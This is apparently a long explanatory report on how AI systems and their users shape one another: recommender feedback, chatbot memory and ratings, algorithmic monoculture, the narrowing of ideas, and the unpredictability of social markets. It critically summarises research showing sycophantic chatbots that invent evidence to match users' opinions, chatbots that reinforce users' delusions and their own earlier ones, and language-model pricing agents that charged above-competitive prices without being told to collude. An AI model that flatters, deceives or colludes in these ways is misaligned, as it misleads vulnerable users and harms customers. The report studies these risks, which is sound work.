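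Night use was still 6.9 per cent higher a week after the campaign ended and 3.6 per cent higher after eight weeks. Overall use stayed 0.8 to 1.0 per cent higher for six weeks, though some of these weekly estimates were only marginally significant. After that, it was indistinguishable from the control group's.

#### Did the recommender learn from the campaign?

Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally showed the algorithm what some users wanted. If a feed rarely includes celebrity videos, the platform collects little evidence about who would enjoy them. In their model, the platform also changes a user's feed only if new evidence shifts its estimate enough to justify an update.

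A user's ideal feed might be 10 per cent celebrity videos, while the platform estimates 2 per cent and changes the feed only when that estimate moves by more than 2 points. If ordinary use gives the new evidence a weight of 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.8 points and the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate rises by 4 points, and the feed changes and stays changed after the bonus ends.

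The feeds did change roughly this way. Of the 38 categories, those that had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos before the experiment gained the most. The share of gaming videos rose by about 3.9 per cent of its previous level, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while the shares of news, car and book videos fell.

The reminders might instead have worked as advertisements for celebrity content. To test this, Luo and colleagues separated what the algorithm recommended from how often people watched the recommended videos. Advertising should have raised the viewing rate most in categories similar to celebrity entertainment, but the rate rose in almost all categories, and the increase was not significantly related to that similarity. A general increase in enthusiasm for the app also seems unlikely, because people did not spend more time on live streams, which the experiment's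 ranking change didn't cover.

This is good evidence that the feed changed, but weaker evidence that the change kept people up. Luo and colleagues could not observe the algorithm's updates directly. The share of celebrity videos rose only from 2.03 to about 2.06 per cent, which seems small for such a large effect. The researchers also expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

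The feed could also have changed partly because users' habits did. If the reminders made people stay on the app later for some other reason, and people watch more gaming videos at 3 a.m., the feed would have adapted to their new habits. The platform could have tested this by excluding the campaign's data from training for a random half of the treated users. If that half's night use had returned to normal sooner than the other half's, the algorithm's learning would have been responsible.

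#### Checks for spillovers

Luo and colleagues first checked that the bonus affected only the people it should have. Among users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the experiment, the two groups were equally likely to see a reminder and used the app the same amount. Among users who had not used it at night in the week before the experiment, the treatment group used it slightly less at night than the control group. The difference was only marginally significant, but the reminders may have worked as intended for a few people.

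Interference through the algorithm is harder to rule out. The algorithm trains on data from all users, so treated users' responses could have changed the control group's feeds as well. Videos that became popular in the treatment group could also have ranked higher for everyone. Either would make the experiment understate the effect. Luo and colleagues did not measure this spillover, but they argue that it was probably small because only a tenth of users were treated, the bonus changed about 0.25 per cent of those users' daily videos, and each user's own history largely determines their feed. If the platform had given the campaign to everyone, the algorithm would have had ten times as many responses to learn from.

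An ordinary A/B test would have detected the increase in the first week, but it would not have shown that much of the increase would remain after the campaign ended. To undo what the algorithm had learned, the platform would probably have had to remove the campaign's data and retrain.

### How chatbots learn from their users

A feed can adjust to a user within days because every swipe is a new data point. A chatbot's underlying model normally stays the same between updates, but the chatbot can still adapt to its users in several ways.

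The quickest feedback loop is the conversation itself. Each reply depends on the messages before it, so a mistaken idea that enters a conversation can shape every later reply. Memory carries information about one person into later sessions. Ratings work more slowly but affect all users, as when OpenAI added thumbs-up feedback to the training of GPT-4o. Later models may also learn from users' conversations, or from web pages that people wrote with a chatbot's help.

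The sleep-reminder result applies most directly to chatbot memory, where a user's reactions change the responses that same user gets later. A chatbot might suggest that a lonely user call a friend. If the user replies with a long, intimate account of the friendship, the chatbot could store it and become a more engaging companion. Nobody has shown that this happens on a large scale.

Learning from ratings is harder to test because it affects the control group too. If a developer gives a flattering model to 1 per cent of users and trains the next model on everyone's ratings, both groups will eventually receive a model that the flattery influenced. An A/B test can measure how people respond to the current model, but not how their responses will change the next one.

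### Beliefs that grow in conversation

The fastest of these loops, the conversation, has received the most study because of reports that some users became delusional after long exchanges with chatbots. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen even to a perfectly rational person. Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, is true. Each round has four steps:

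1. The user voices an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to the current strength of belief in it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one says whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to invent the evidence.
4. The user updates by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

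Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of chatbot sycophancy. Each message supporting a belief multiplied its odds by 1.5, so a simulated user who started at even odds became 99 per cent sure of a false belief after receiving 12 more messages for it than against it. Users almost never became this sure with an impartial chatbot. They did so significantly more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and half of them did when every reply was. Chatbots that made up evidence at random did less harm than ones that made it up to please the user, so the feedback between users' beliefs and the chatbot's replies caused part of the harm.

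Banning invented evidence reduced the problem but didn't end it. When a user voices the false view, a chatbot that picks at random between two true pieces of evidence will support that view 40 per cent of the time. A chatbot that picks a supporting fact whenever it has one will do so 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²). Someone who has begun to lean towards the falsehood will therefore hear more true facts for it than against it. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to correct for this, were also less vulnerable but not immune.

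The rational user that Chandra and colleagues simulate has no other source of information, whereas a real person can ask a doctor, read a newspaper or lose interest. Their view that this user is an upper limit on how well real people could resist is therefore too strong in this respect. The model shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how common it is.

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) tested a similar loop with a real model, GPT-4o-mini, in 300 simulated conversations. Paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa. Because the users were simulated, the result is better evidence of how GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid user than of how people react to the chatbot.

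#### Evidence from real conversations

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labelled 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another, and how quickly this effect faded.

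A model in which the chatbot and the user influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user. Users had a strong immediate influence on the chatbot, but this influence halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's influence on users was weaker and lasted somewhat longer. The largest overall influence was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds of another one, and for a quarter of its messages they raised the odds at least sevenfold.

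If this is right, reducing sycophancy will only partly solve the problem, because a chatbot that tends to be consistent may also stick to its own mistakes. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply. Most tests that simulate a delusional user check only whether the chatbot avoids harmful replies.

The study shows that chatbot messages help to predict what users write next, but it can't prove that the chatbots made anyone's delusions worse, because something else could have driven both sets of messages. For example, a user entering a manic episode might first ask stranger questions, get strange answers, and then express open delusions that would have developed anyway. People have long worked radio and television into delusions that those technologies didn't necessarily cause. With so many messages, even a small influence would be statistically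 significant, so the better fit is weak evidence of its size.

The labels are also imperfect. For about a third of the user messages that the language model flagged as delusional, at least two of three human raters disagreed. The 19 people were not typical users, because they had donated their logs to a study of chatbot harms, mostly through a support group. A trial that deliberately encouraged delusions would be unethical, but developers could randomise safeguards, such as a prompt to start a new conversation, and compare the outcomes.

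### From one conversation to a whole population

Feedback through training could affect even people who have never had a strange conversation with a chatbot. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn them again from people who are now more confident. A user who hears their own opinion from a chatbot may count it again as independent confirmation, and so may the developer who trains on the user's next message.

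In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which combines what everyone believes. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer with certainty if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

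and otherwise finds the truth. The left-hand side measures how much of a belief comes back after one trip from the users to the AI and back again, so it works much like e in the cooking example.

Qiu and colleagues call this a weak condition, since with 100 people both weights need only be above 0.1. But whether it is weak depends on how λ₁ changes with the number of users. If the AI gives all its users together the weight of a single person, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each individual usually falls as a group grows. They also note that fact-checking, and abilities that a model doesn't learn from people, may counteract the loop.

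They next simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them consult an "authority" that secretly took its views from the group. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of the scale. However, the authority read everyone's opinion in every round, which is far quicker and more direct than training a real chatbot.

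For real-world evidence, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They measured the diversity of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages over a year. The trend in diversity turned downwards each of the three times a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 replaced an old one. But over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4's users and rose among GPT-3.5's. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

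These results are consistent with the hypothesis but support it only weakly. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its more recent training data, and people may have started using it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

The two kinds of loop could also have opposite effects on a society. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who began undecided became certain of opposite things because the chatbot agreed with each of them. In the lock-in model, everyone ends up with the same belief because they all share one AI. Personalisation and memory may make the first outcome more likely, and shared training the second, so it is hard to predict even whether a chatbot will increase or reduce the diversity of opinion.

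Qiu and colleagues think developers are well placed to find out, because they can run randomised experiments on their own chatbots. A developer could train two versions of its next model that differ only in whether they learn from recent users' ratings and conversations, give them to separate random groups, and survey both groups' opinions for several months. This would test only one cycle of the feedback loop. But if the two groups' opinions stayed equally varied, a large effect from each update would be less likely. If one group's opinions became more varied than the other's, the developer would know that its training data were part of the cause.

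## Many people and agents relying on the same model

A model can change a population even if it never learns from its users, because they all receive the same mistakes and habits.

### Shared and independent errors

Suppose 1,000 clients each consult a different adviser, and each adviser independently gives a wrong answer 1 per cent of the time. On average 10 clients get a wrong answer, and the number almost never exceeds 25. If all 1,000 instead ask one model, which gives everyone the same wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, the average is still 10, but there is a 99 per cent chance that no client gets a wrong answer and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do.

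If N people each face an error rate of p, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect from cluster randomisation. The standard deviation is about 3 clients with independent advisers and about 99 with a single model. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it from about 3 to 32.

Each client's risk is the same in both cases, so the difference matters only when many simultaneous errors do more damage than the same errors spread out. A compensation fund that can pay 50 clients would almost always be large enough if the clients used independent advisers. If they all used the shared model, the fund would be too small one time in 100 and would leave 950 people unpaid. If the wrong advice was to sell a particular share, the clients would also drive down the price for one another.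 However, the developer can correct a shared error for everyone at once.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. Averaging N equally good forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten such agents got 67.6 per cent of questions right, no better than a single agent, which got 70.2 per cent.

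### How independent rival models are

Asking another company's model helps less than one might expect, because when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, the average was 60 per cent, compared with a third if the models had guessed at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

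Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Some of this agreement may come from questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, which would make independent people agree too. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found shared errors in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, although the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

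Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of them (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. This comparison probably overstates the harm, because some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and accurate independent recruiters would have rejected many of them too.

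### When a more accurate tool gives worse results

A shared tool can lower the quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

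Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm, and rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, here 0.5 for a recruiter and 0.46 for the algorithm. The recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The average value of each firm's hire is as follows.

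| Firm A uses | Firm B uses | Firm A's hire | Firm B's hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Recruiter | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| Algorithm | Recruiter | 63.8 | 61.4 |
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 61.8 | 61.8 |

Each of the two firms gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, both do worse than if neither had. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, both firms miss that person, whereas an independent recruiter might notice the mistake.

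The general proof has three steps:

1. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a recruiter, the firm that hires second would do better with an independent ranking. When its own favourite is still available, that candidate is on average better than the second name on a shared list.
2. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with either method.
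3. At that point, a firm with a recruiter would do better if its rival also used a recruiter, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. Just above that point, each firm strictly prefers the algorithm and both still lose.

The result holds only for some levels of accuracy, and a nearly perfect algorithm would help both firms. The loss in the example is less than half a per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan also count only the value to employers. Kim and colleagues cite theoretical work in which applicants gain on average, because those whom every firm likes can choose among several offers.

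### Saving effort by accepting the default

People's writing and design work can become more alike, even though there may be no wrong answer for them to share. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) explain this by modelling users who know what they want but find it tiring to describe.

Each user has a preferred result, such as a level of formality, and preferences follow a bell curve. The AI knows the curve and combines the user's instructions with its default, which is the population's average:

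output = w × instructions + (1 − w) × default

More detailed instructions raise w but take more effort to write. This effort equals −(λ/2) × ln(1 − w), where λ measures how hard it is to communicate with the AI. The user picks the w that minimises the sum of this effort and the expected squared gap between the output and the preferred result. If that sum is still higher than the fixed effort of working without the AI, the user does the work alone.

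With a standard deviation of 1, λ = 1 and a fixed cost of 1, about 61 per cent of people accept the default without giving any guidance. Another 24 per cent give some instructions, and the 15 per cent with the most unusual tastes work alone. The variance of what people produce falls by more than a quarter, although everyone behaves rationally and the AI is unbiased. The work of people with moderately unusual tastes changes most, because the default is already close to what people with typical tastes want, and people with very unusual tastes don't use the AI.

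The effect can build up if later models train on this narrower output, though Castro and colleagues find that users may respond by giving the model more detail or by no longer using it.

### Experiments on ideas and stories

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than those by writers who worked alone, and less creative writers gained the most.

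But access to AI ideas also made stories more similar to the others in their group. The increase was 9 to 11 per cent of the range of similarity scores among people who wrote alone. The effect was modest, but the ideas were only three sentences long. The writers were in a similar position to the two firms, since each gained from the tool while the collection became less varied.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which only 6 per cent of ChatGPT's ideas for toys were unique, while all of the human ideas were. It also reports that 52,000 chess players improved with the help of AI analysis but converged on similar openings.

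#### Similarity across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether using different models would restore the variety. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 replies per request from each. They converted every reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the closest match. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

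These similarity scores are hard to interpret because replies to the same request score high even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that pairs of replies with clearly different ideas score about 0.7 if they answer the same request. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of the original tests. Some convergence therefore remains, but much of the apparent similarity comes from answering the same question.

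Schaeffer and colleagues also counted what 15 newer models compared time to, and found a river in 80 per cent of 750 replies. It is unclear whether this is unusually high, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity and nobody had measured how often they would do so in this test. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

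Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, did have human baselines: 87 stories, about 3,000 unusual uses for everyday objects, and 659 advertising slogans. Their measure is

ρ = (1 − average similarity of AI outputs) / (1 − average similarity of human outputs)

The diversity ratio ρ equals 1 when the AI's outputs are as varied as people's. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 1 on all three tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 for slogans. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. When Azad and Baten counted how often two answers proposed the same use for an object, the three models scored between 0.72 and 0.94.

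The models may also be growing more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses task, the average distance between answers from different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32. Each model answered each request once, and changes in the length or layout of replies could explain part of the trend.

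Together, these studies are good evidence that models produce less varied ideas than people do. They are weaker evidence about effects on a whole culture, because users choose, edit and reject a model's suggestions. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of tasks, users and AI systems, and did not systematically examine how to predict changes in diversity.

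### Words that spread

Researchers can look for such effects outside the laboratory by tracking words that models use much more often than people used to, such as "delve". Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared word frequencies in biomedical abstracts before and after ChatGPT's release, and estimated that people had used language models on at least 13.5 per cent of the abstracts from 2024. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often also became more common in recorded talks and podcasts.

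Language models seem to change the style of writing more than its content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the models made the writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same.

Word counts in papers mostly show that people use chatbots to write, not that they write differently without one. Speech is better evidence of a changed habit, but speakers may be reading a script that a chatbot wrote, or may have picked up a word from colleagues who have never used a chatbot. Word counts can also miss chatbots' influence, because authors may delete words that have become known as signs of AI. And a few fashionable words could spread without making the language as a whole less varied.

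### Agents acting for users

Some models now act as agents for people, for instance by buying goods or setting prices, and these agents respond to one another. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* summarises a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues, who examined such interactions with a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word from a short list. They receive a reward if the words match and a penalty if they don't. Over many rounds, the group settles on one word, although no agent organises this.

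In one game, a group of agents sometimes settled on a word that a single agent would be unlikely to choose. A developer that tested one agent at a time could therefore predict the wrong convention. The game is much simpler than real work, where agents have different goals and people can overrule them. But the result suggests that developers should test groups of agents as well as single agents.

Pricing agents could settle on a convention that is expensive for customers. Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs them £6, to 100 customers a day. If both charge £10 and split the customers evenly, each earns £200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to £9 wins every customer and earns £300, but if the other matches the price the next day, each then earns £150 a day. By the end of the third day, the first shop has lost its £100 gain, and it earns £50 a day less than it did at £10 from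 then on. Two agents that each expect the other to match a price cut may therefore keep the price at £10 without ever communicating.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that pricing agents running on a language model charged more than the competitive price in simulated markets, without any instruction to collude. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how much more they charged. Real markets may be more competitive, since new sellers can enter and costs keep changing. But if many shops use the same model with the same default instructions, a developer could accidentally raise prices across a market.

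### What a developer can change

The simplest remedy is to make the choice of words more random by raising a setting called temperature. In Azad and Baten's tests, the highest temperature gave more varied ideas than the lowest for every model and task. Raising the temperature helps with slogans but much less with factual errors. If a wrong answer has a 95 per cent probability, nearly all of the 1,000 clients will still receive it. More randomness could also cause errors on questions the model would otherwise get right.

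Varied instructions can have a larger effect. When Azad and Baten gave each model a mixture of 32 personalities, GPT-5.4's diversity score for slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment by giving writers ideas from ten AI personas. The writers' stories were as varied as those of people working alone. A developer could add randomly chosen instructions of this kind to the system prompt, so users would not have to do anything.

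More varied wording doesn't always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording prompts, for example by asking models to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among the replies the researchers could classify, the most effective rewordings cut the share expressing the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not test whether the replies were as good as before. According to *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024), restoring the full variety of a model's source texts could bring back harmful or toxic material.

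Personalisation addresses the effort of communicating with the AI in Castro and colleagues' model. Halving that effort would reduce the share of users who accept the default from 61 to about 55 per cent in the example above, so most would still accept it. An assistant can also ask users for information instead of waiting for it. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people whose chatbot asked them questions had more varied ideas after the conversation than before it, and more varied ideas than people who received a ready-made suggestion.

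Changing the model itself may be harder. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, fine-tuned a small base model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the model still chose a river in 48 per cent of its answers and had not learned the sandwich comparison. It learned the comparison when the same example was repeated five to seven times. The researchers conclude that the convergence probably begins when a model first learns from large amounts of text, and that later training mostly reveals or strengthens it.

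Rival models can also produce similar output, because companies train them on much of the same text. In *IDEAFix* (2026), better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas from different companies' models remained similar to one another. A developer acting alone would reach only its own users. Suppose three chatbots each have a third of the market and each compares time to a river in 80 per cent of replies about time. If one developer cuts its chatbot's rate to 35 per cent, the rate across the market falls only to 65 per cent.

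A second model helps with factual errors only if it gets different questions wrong. Developers can measure this before release by giving their own and their rivals' models the same questions, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the most accurate pairs will often make the same mistakes. A check that doesn't depend on a language model, such as a calculator, an official database or a human expert, is more likely to catch these shared mistakes.

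## Predicting populations whose members influence one another

When people can see and copy one another's choices, a small early difference may grow until it decides the outcome. A developer could then know its model and users very well and still be unable to predict what they will do together. Some of the clearest evidence for this comes from an experiment with pop songs.

### The Music Lab experiment

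The most successful songs and books sell many times more than average ones. They may be much better, or their success may depend partly on what the first few customers happen to choose. Eight publishers turned down the first Harry Potter book, according to Salganik and Watts's *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (2009), so if quality explains its success, those experts misjudged it. Sales figures can't settle the question, because they don't show how the same book would have sold if its first customers had chosen differently.

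In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several histories of the same songs' popularity. Their two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of them from a website popular with teenagers. On the experimenters' site, Music Lab, participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked.

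The website assigned each visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, the social worlds, they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In each experiment, about 700 people entered each social world and about 1,400 entered the independent one.

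The researchers defined a song's success as its market share, meaning its share of all downloads in a world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient:

G = (average gap between two songs' market shares) / (2 × average market share)

This is 0 if all songs do equally well and close to 1 if one song gets every download. To measure a song's unpredictability, they averaged the gap between its market shares over every pair of worlds. For example, a song with 10, 3 and 2 per cent of downloads in three worlds has gaps of 7, 8 and 1 points, so its unpredictability is about 5.3 points. An experiment's unpredictability is the average over its 48 songs.

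Two groups of 700 people would differ slightly even if nobody influenced anyone. To allow for this, the researchers split the independent world at random into two halves, compared them, and repeated this 1,000 times.

In the first experiment, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors in the social worlds saw them in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much more prominent.

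| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song, social worlds | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Gini coefficient, independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Gini coefficient, social worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, success was more unequal and less predictable in the social worlds than in the independent one. Unpredictability was about 50 per cent higher in the second experiment than in the first, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6 per cent of the time. Quality still mattered, if a song's popularity in the independent world is a fair measure of it. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

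The second experiment changed the position of the songs as well as the prominence of the counts, and people may click on whatever is at the top of a list. Later experiments tried to separate the two effects. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), one found that position mattered twice as much as social influence, and another found no evidence that social influence mattered. So on a social media feed, the order of the posts may matter more than the number of likes.

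### Why better information would not have been enough

All eight social worlds had the same songs and the same starting counts, and random assignment made their visitors alike. A forecast based on the songs or on visitors' tastes would therefore have been the same for every world. If a song got 2 per cent of downloads in one world and 10 per cent in another, that forecast would be wrong by an average of at least 4 percentage points across the two.

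A simple model shows how such differences arise. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its current share of downloads. After 1,000 more downloads, every possible split of them is equally likely, so a 1,000–0 split is as likely as a 500–500 split. If each listener instead chose by tossing a coin, each song would get between 47 and 53 per cent of them about 95 per cent of the time.

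Salganik and Watts estimated how much market research would have helped to predict the songs' success. They added up the forecast errors for all 48 songs, giving a total between 0 (a perfect forecast) and 2 (the worst possible). In the second experiment, guessing that every song would do equally well gave an error of 0.77. Using the songs' market shares in the independent world reduced this by 16 per cent, to 0.65. In a third experiment, with 2,930 mostly older participants, the same information reduced the error by 38 per cent.

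Success in one market was almost useless for predicting success in another. Compared with the equal-shares guess, using results from a social world in the third experiment to predict the second reduced the error by only 2 per cent, and using results from the second to predict the third increased it by 3 per cent. The two groups had somewhat different tastes, and chance also had a large effect on each result. A developer that sees a feature catch on in one country may likewise learn less than it expects about whether the feature will catch on in the next.

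Observing the start of the process is more informative. In the two-song model, a song with 70 of the first 100 downloads will end up with between about 61 and 79 per cent of downloads about 95 per cent of the time. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) applied a related idea to the Music Lab data and developed algorithms to pick the winners very early. This is a good reason to release a system in stages and monitor it closely. The developer might not know in advance which habit will spread, but it could notice one spreading while few people have it.

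#### What was predictable

The inequality in the songs' popularity was much easier to predict than which songs would win. Every social world in the second experiment was more unequal than the most unequal one in the first. The third experiment also used the sorted list, and its social worlds were about as unequal as those in the second, although different songs did well. The ballad "Life's Mystery" was in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight social worlds, but came fifth and sixth in the two social worlds of the third. A developer that sorts posts by popularity could therefore be fairly confident that attention will become more concentrated, without knowing which posts will benefit.

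How unpredictable a market is also depends on its design. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyses a mathematical model of a market like Music Lab. In the model, if the site ranks songs by quality instead of popularity, the market becomes predictable and social influence helps good songs succeed. To rank this way, a platform needs a reliable measure of quality that does not come from popularity. It could ask independent listeners to rate songs, but the quality of a political argument or marriage advice would be much harder to measure.

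#### From songs to slower changes

Music Lab involved very small decisions. The typical visitor listened to one song and downloaded none. People could take part only once and could not discuss the songs. The first two experiments lasted 69 and 83 days. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and the media also play a part.

The experiment provides little evidence about changes such as those in a generation's trust in doctors or its ability to write. These changes develop over years, and people can reconsider their choices, whereas a download count never falls. Schools, laws and prices may counteract a trend or reinforce it. Over that time, small influences might cancel out, or an early lead might become permanent.

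Evidence from Twitter suggests that forecasts remain limited outside the laboratory. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how far posts would spread, using an unprecedented amount of data on users, content and past performance. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. They estimated that even much better data and models would not explain much more, and that the limit on accuracy is probably lower in systems with less data.

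### How well people forecast social outcomes

Individual lives are also hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition based on a study that followed thousands of American children from birth. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the period up to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could train their models on the outcomes for half of the families.

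The organisers scored the forecasts for other families with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the forecast) / (squared error of guessing the average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The best entries were only somewhat better than a simple model with four expert-chosen variables, and the teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

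To test whether the organisers had chosen six unusually difficult outcomes, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Height and household income were much more predictable, with R² above 0.5. The researchers used standard methods and half of the available families, so newer methods or larger datasets might do better.

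*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in the Netherlands in which researchers tried to predict who would have a child within three years. Some models used official records on about 6 million people, while others used a survey of 1,382. The organizers scored the models with F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and is usually right when it predicts that someone will.

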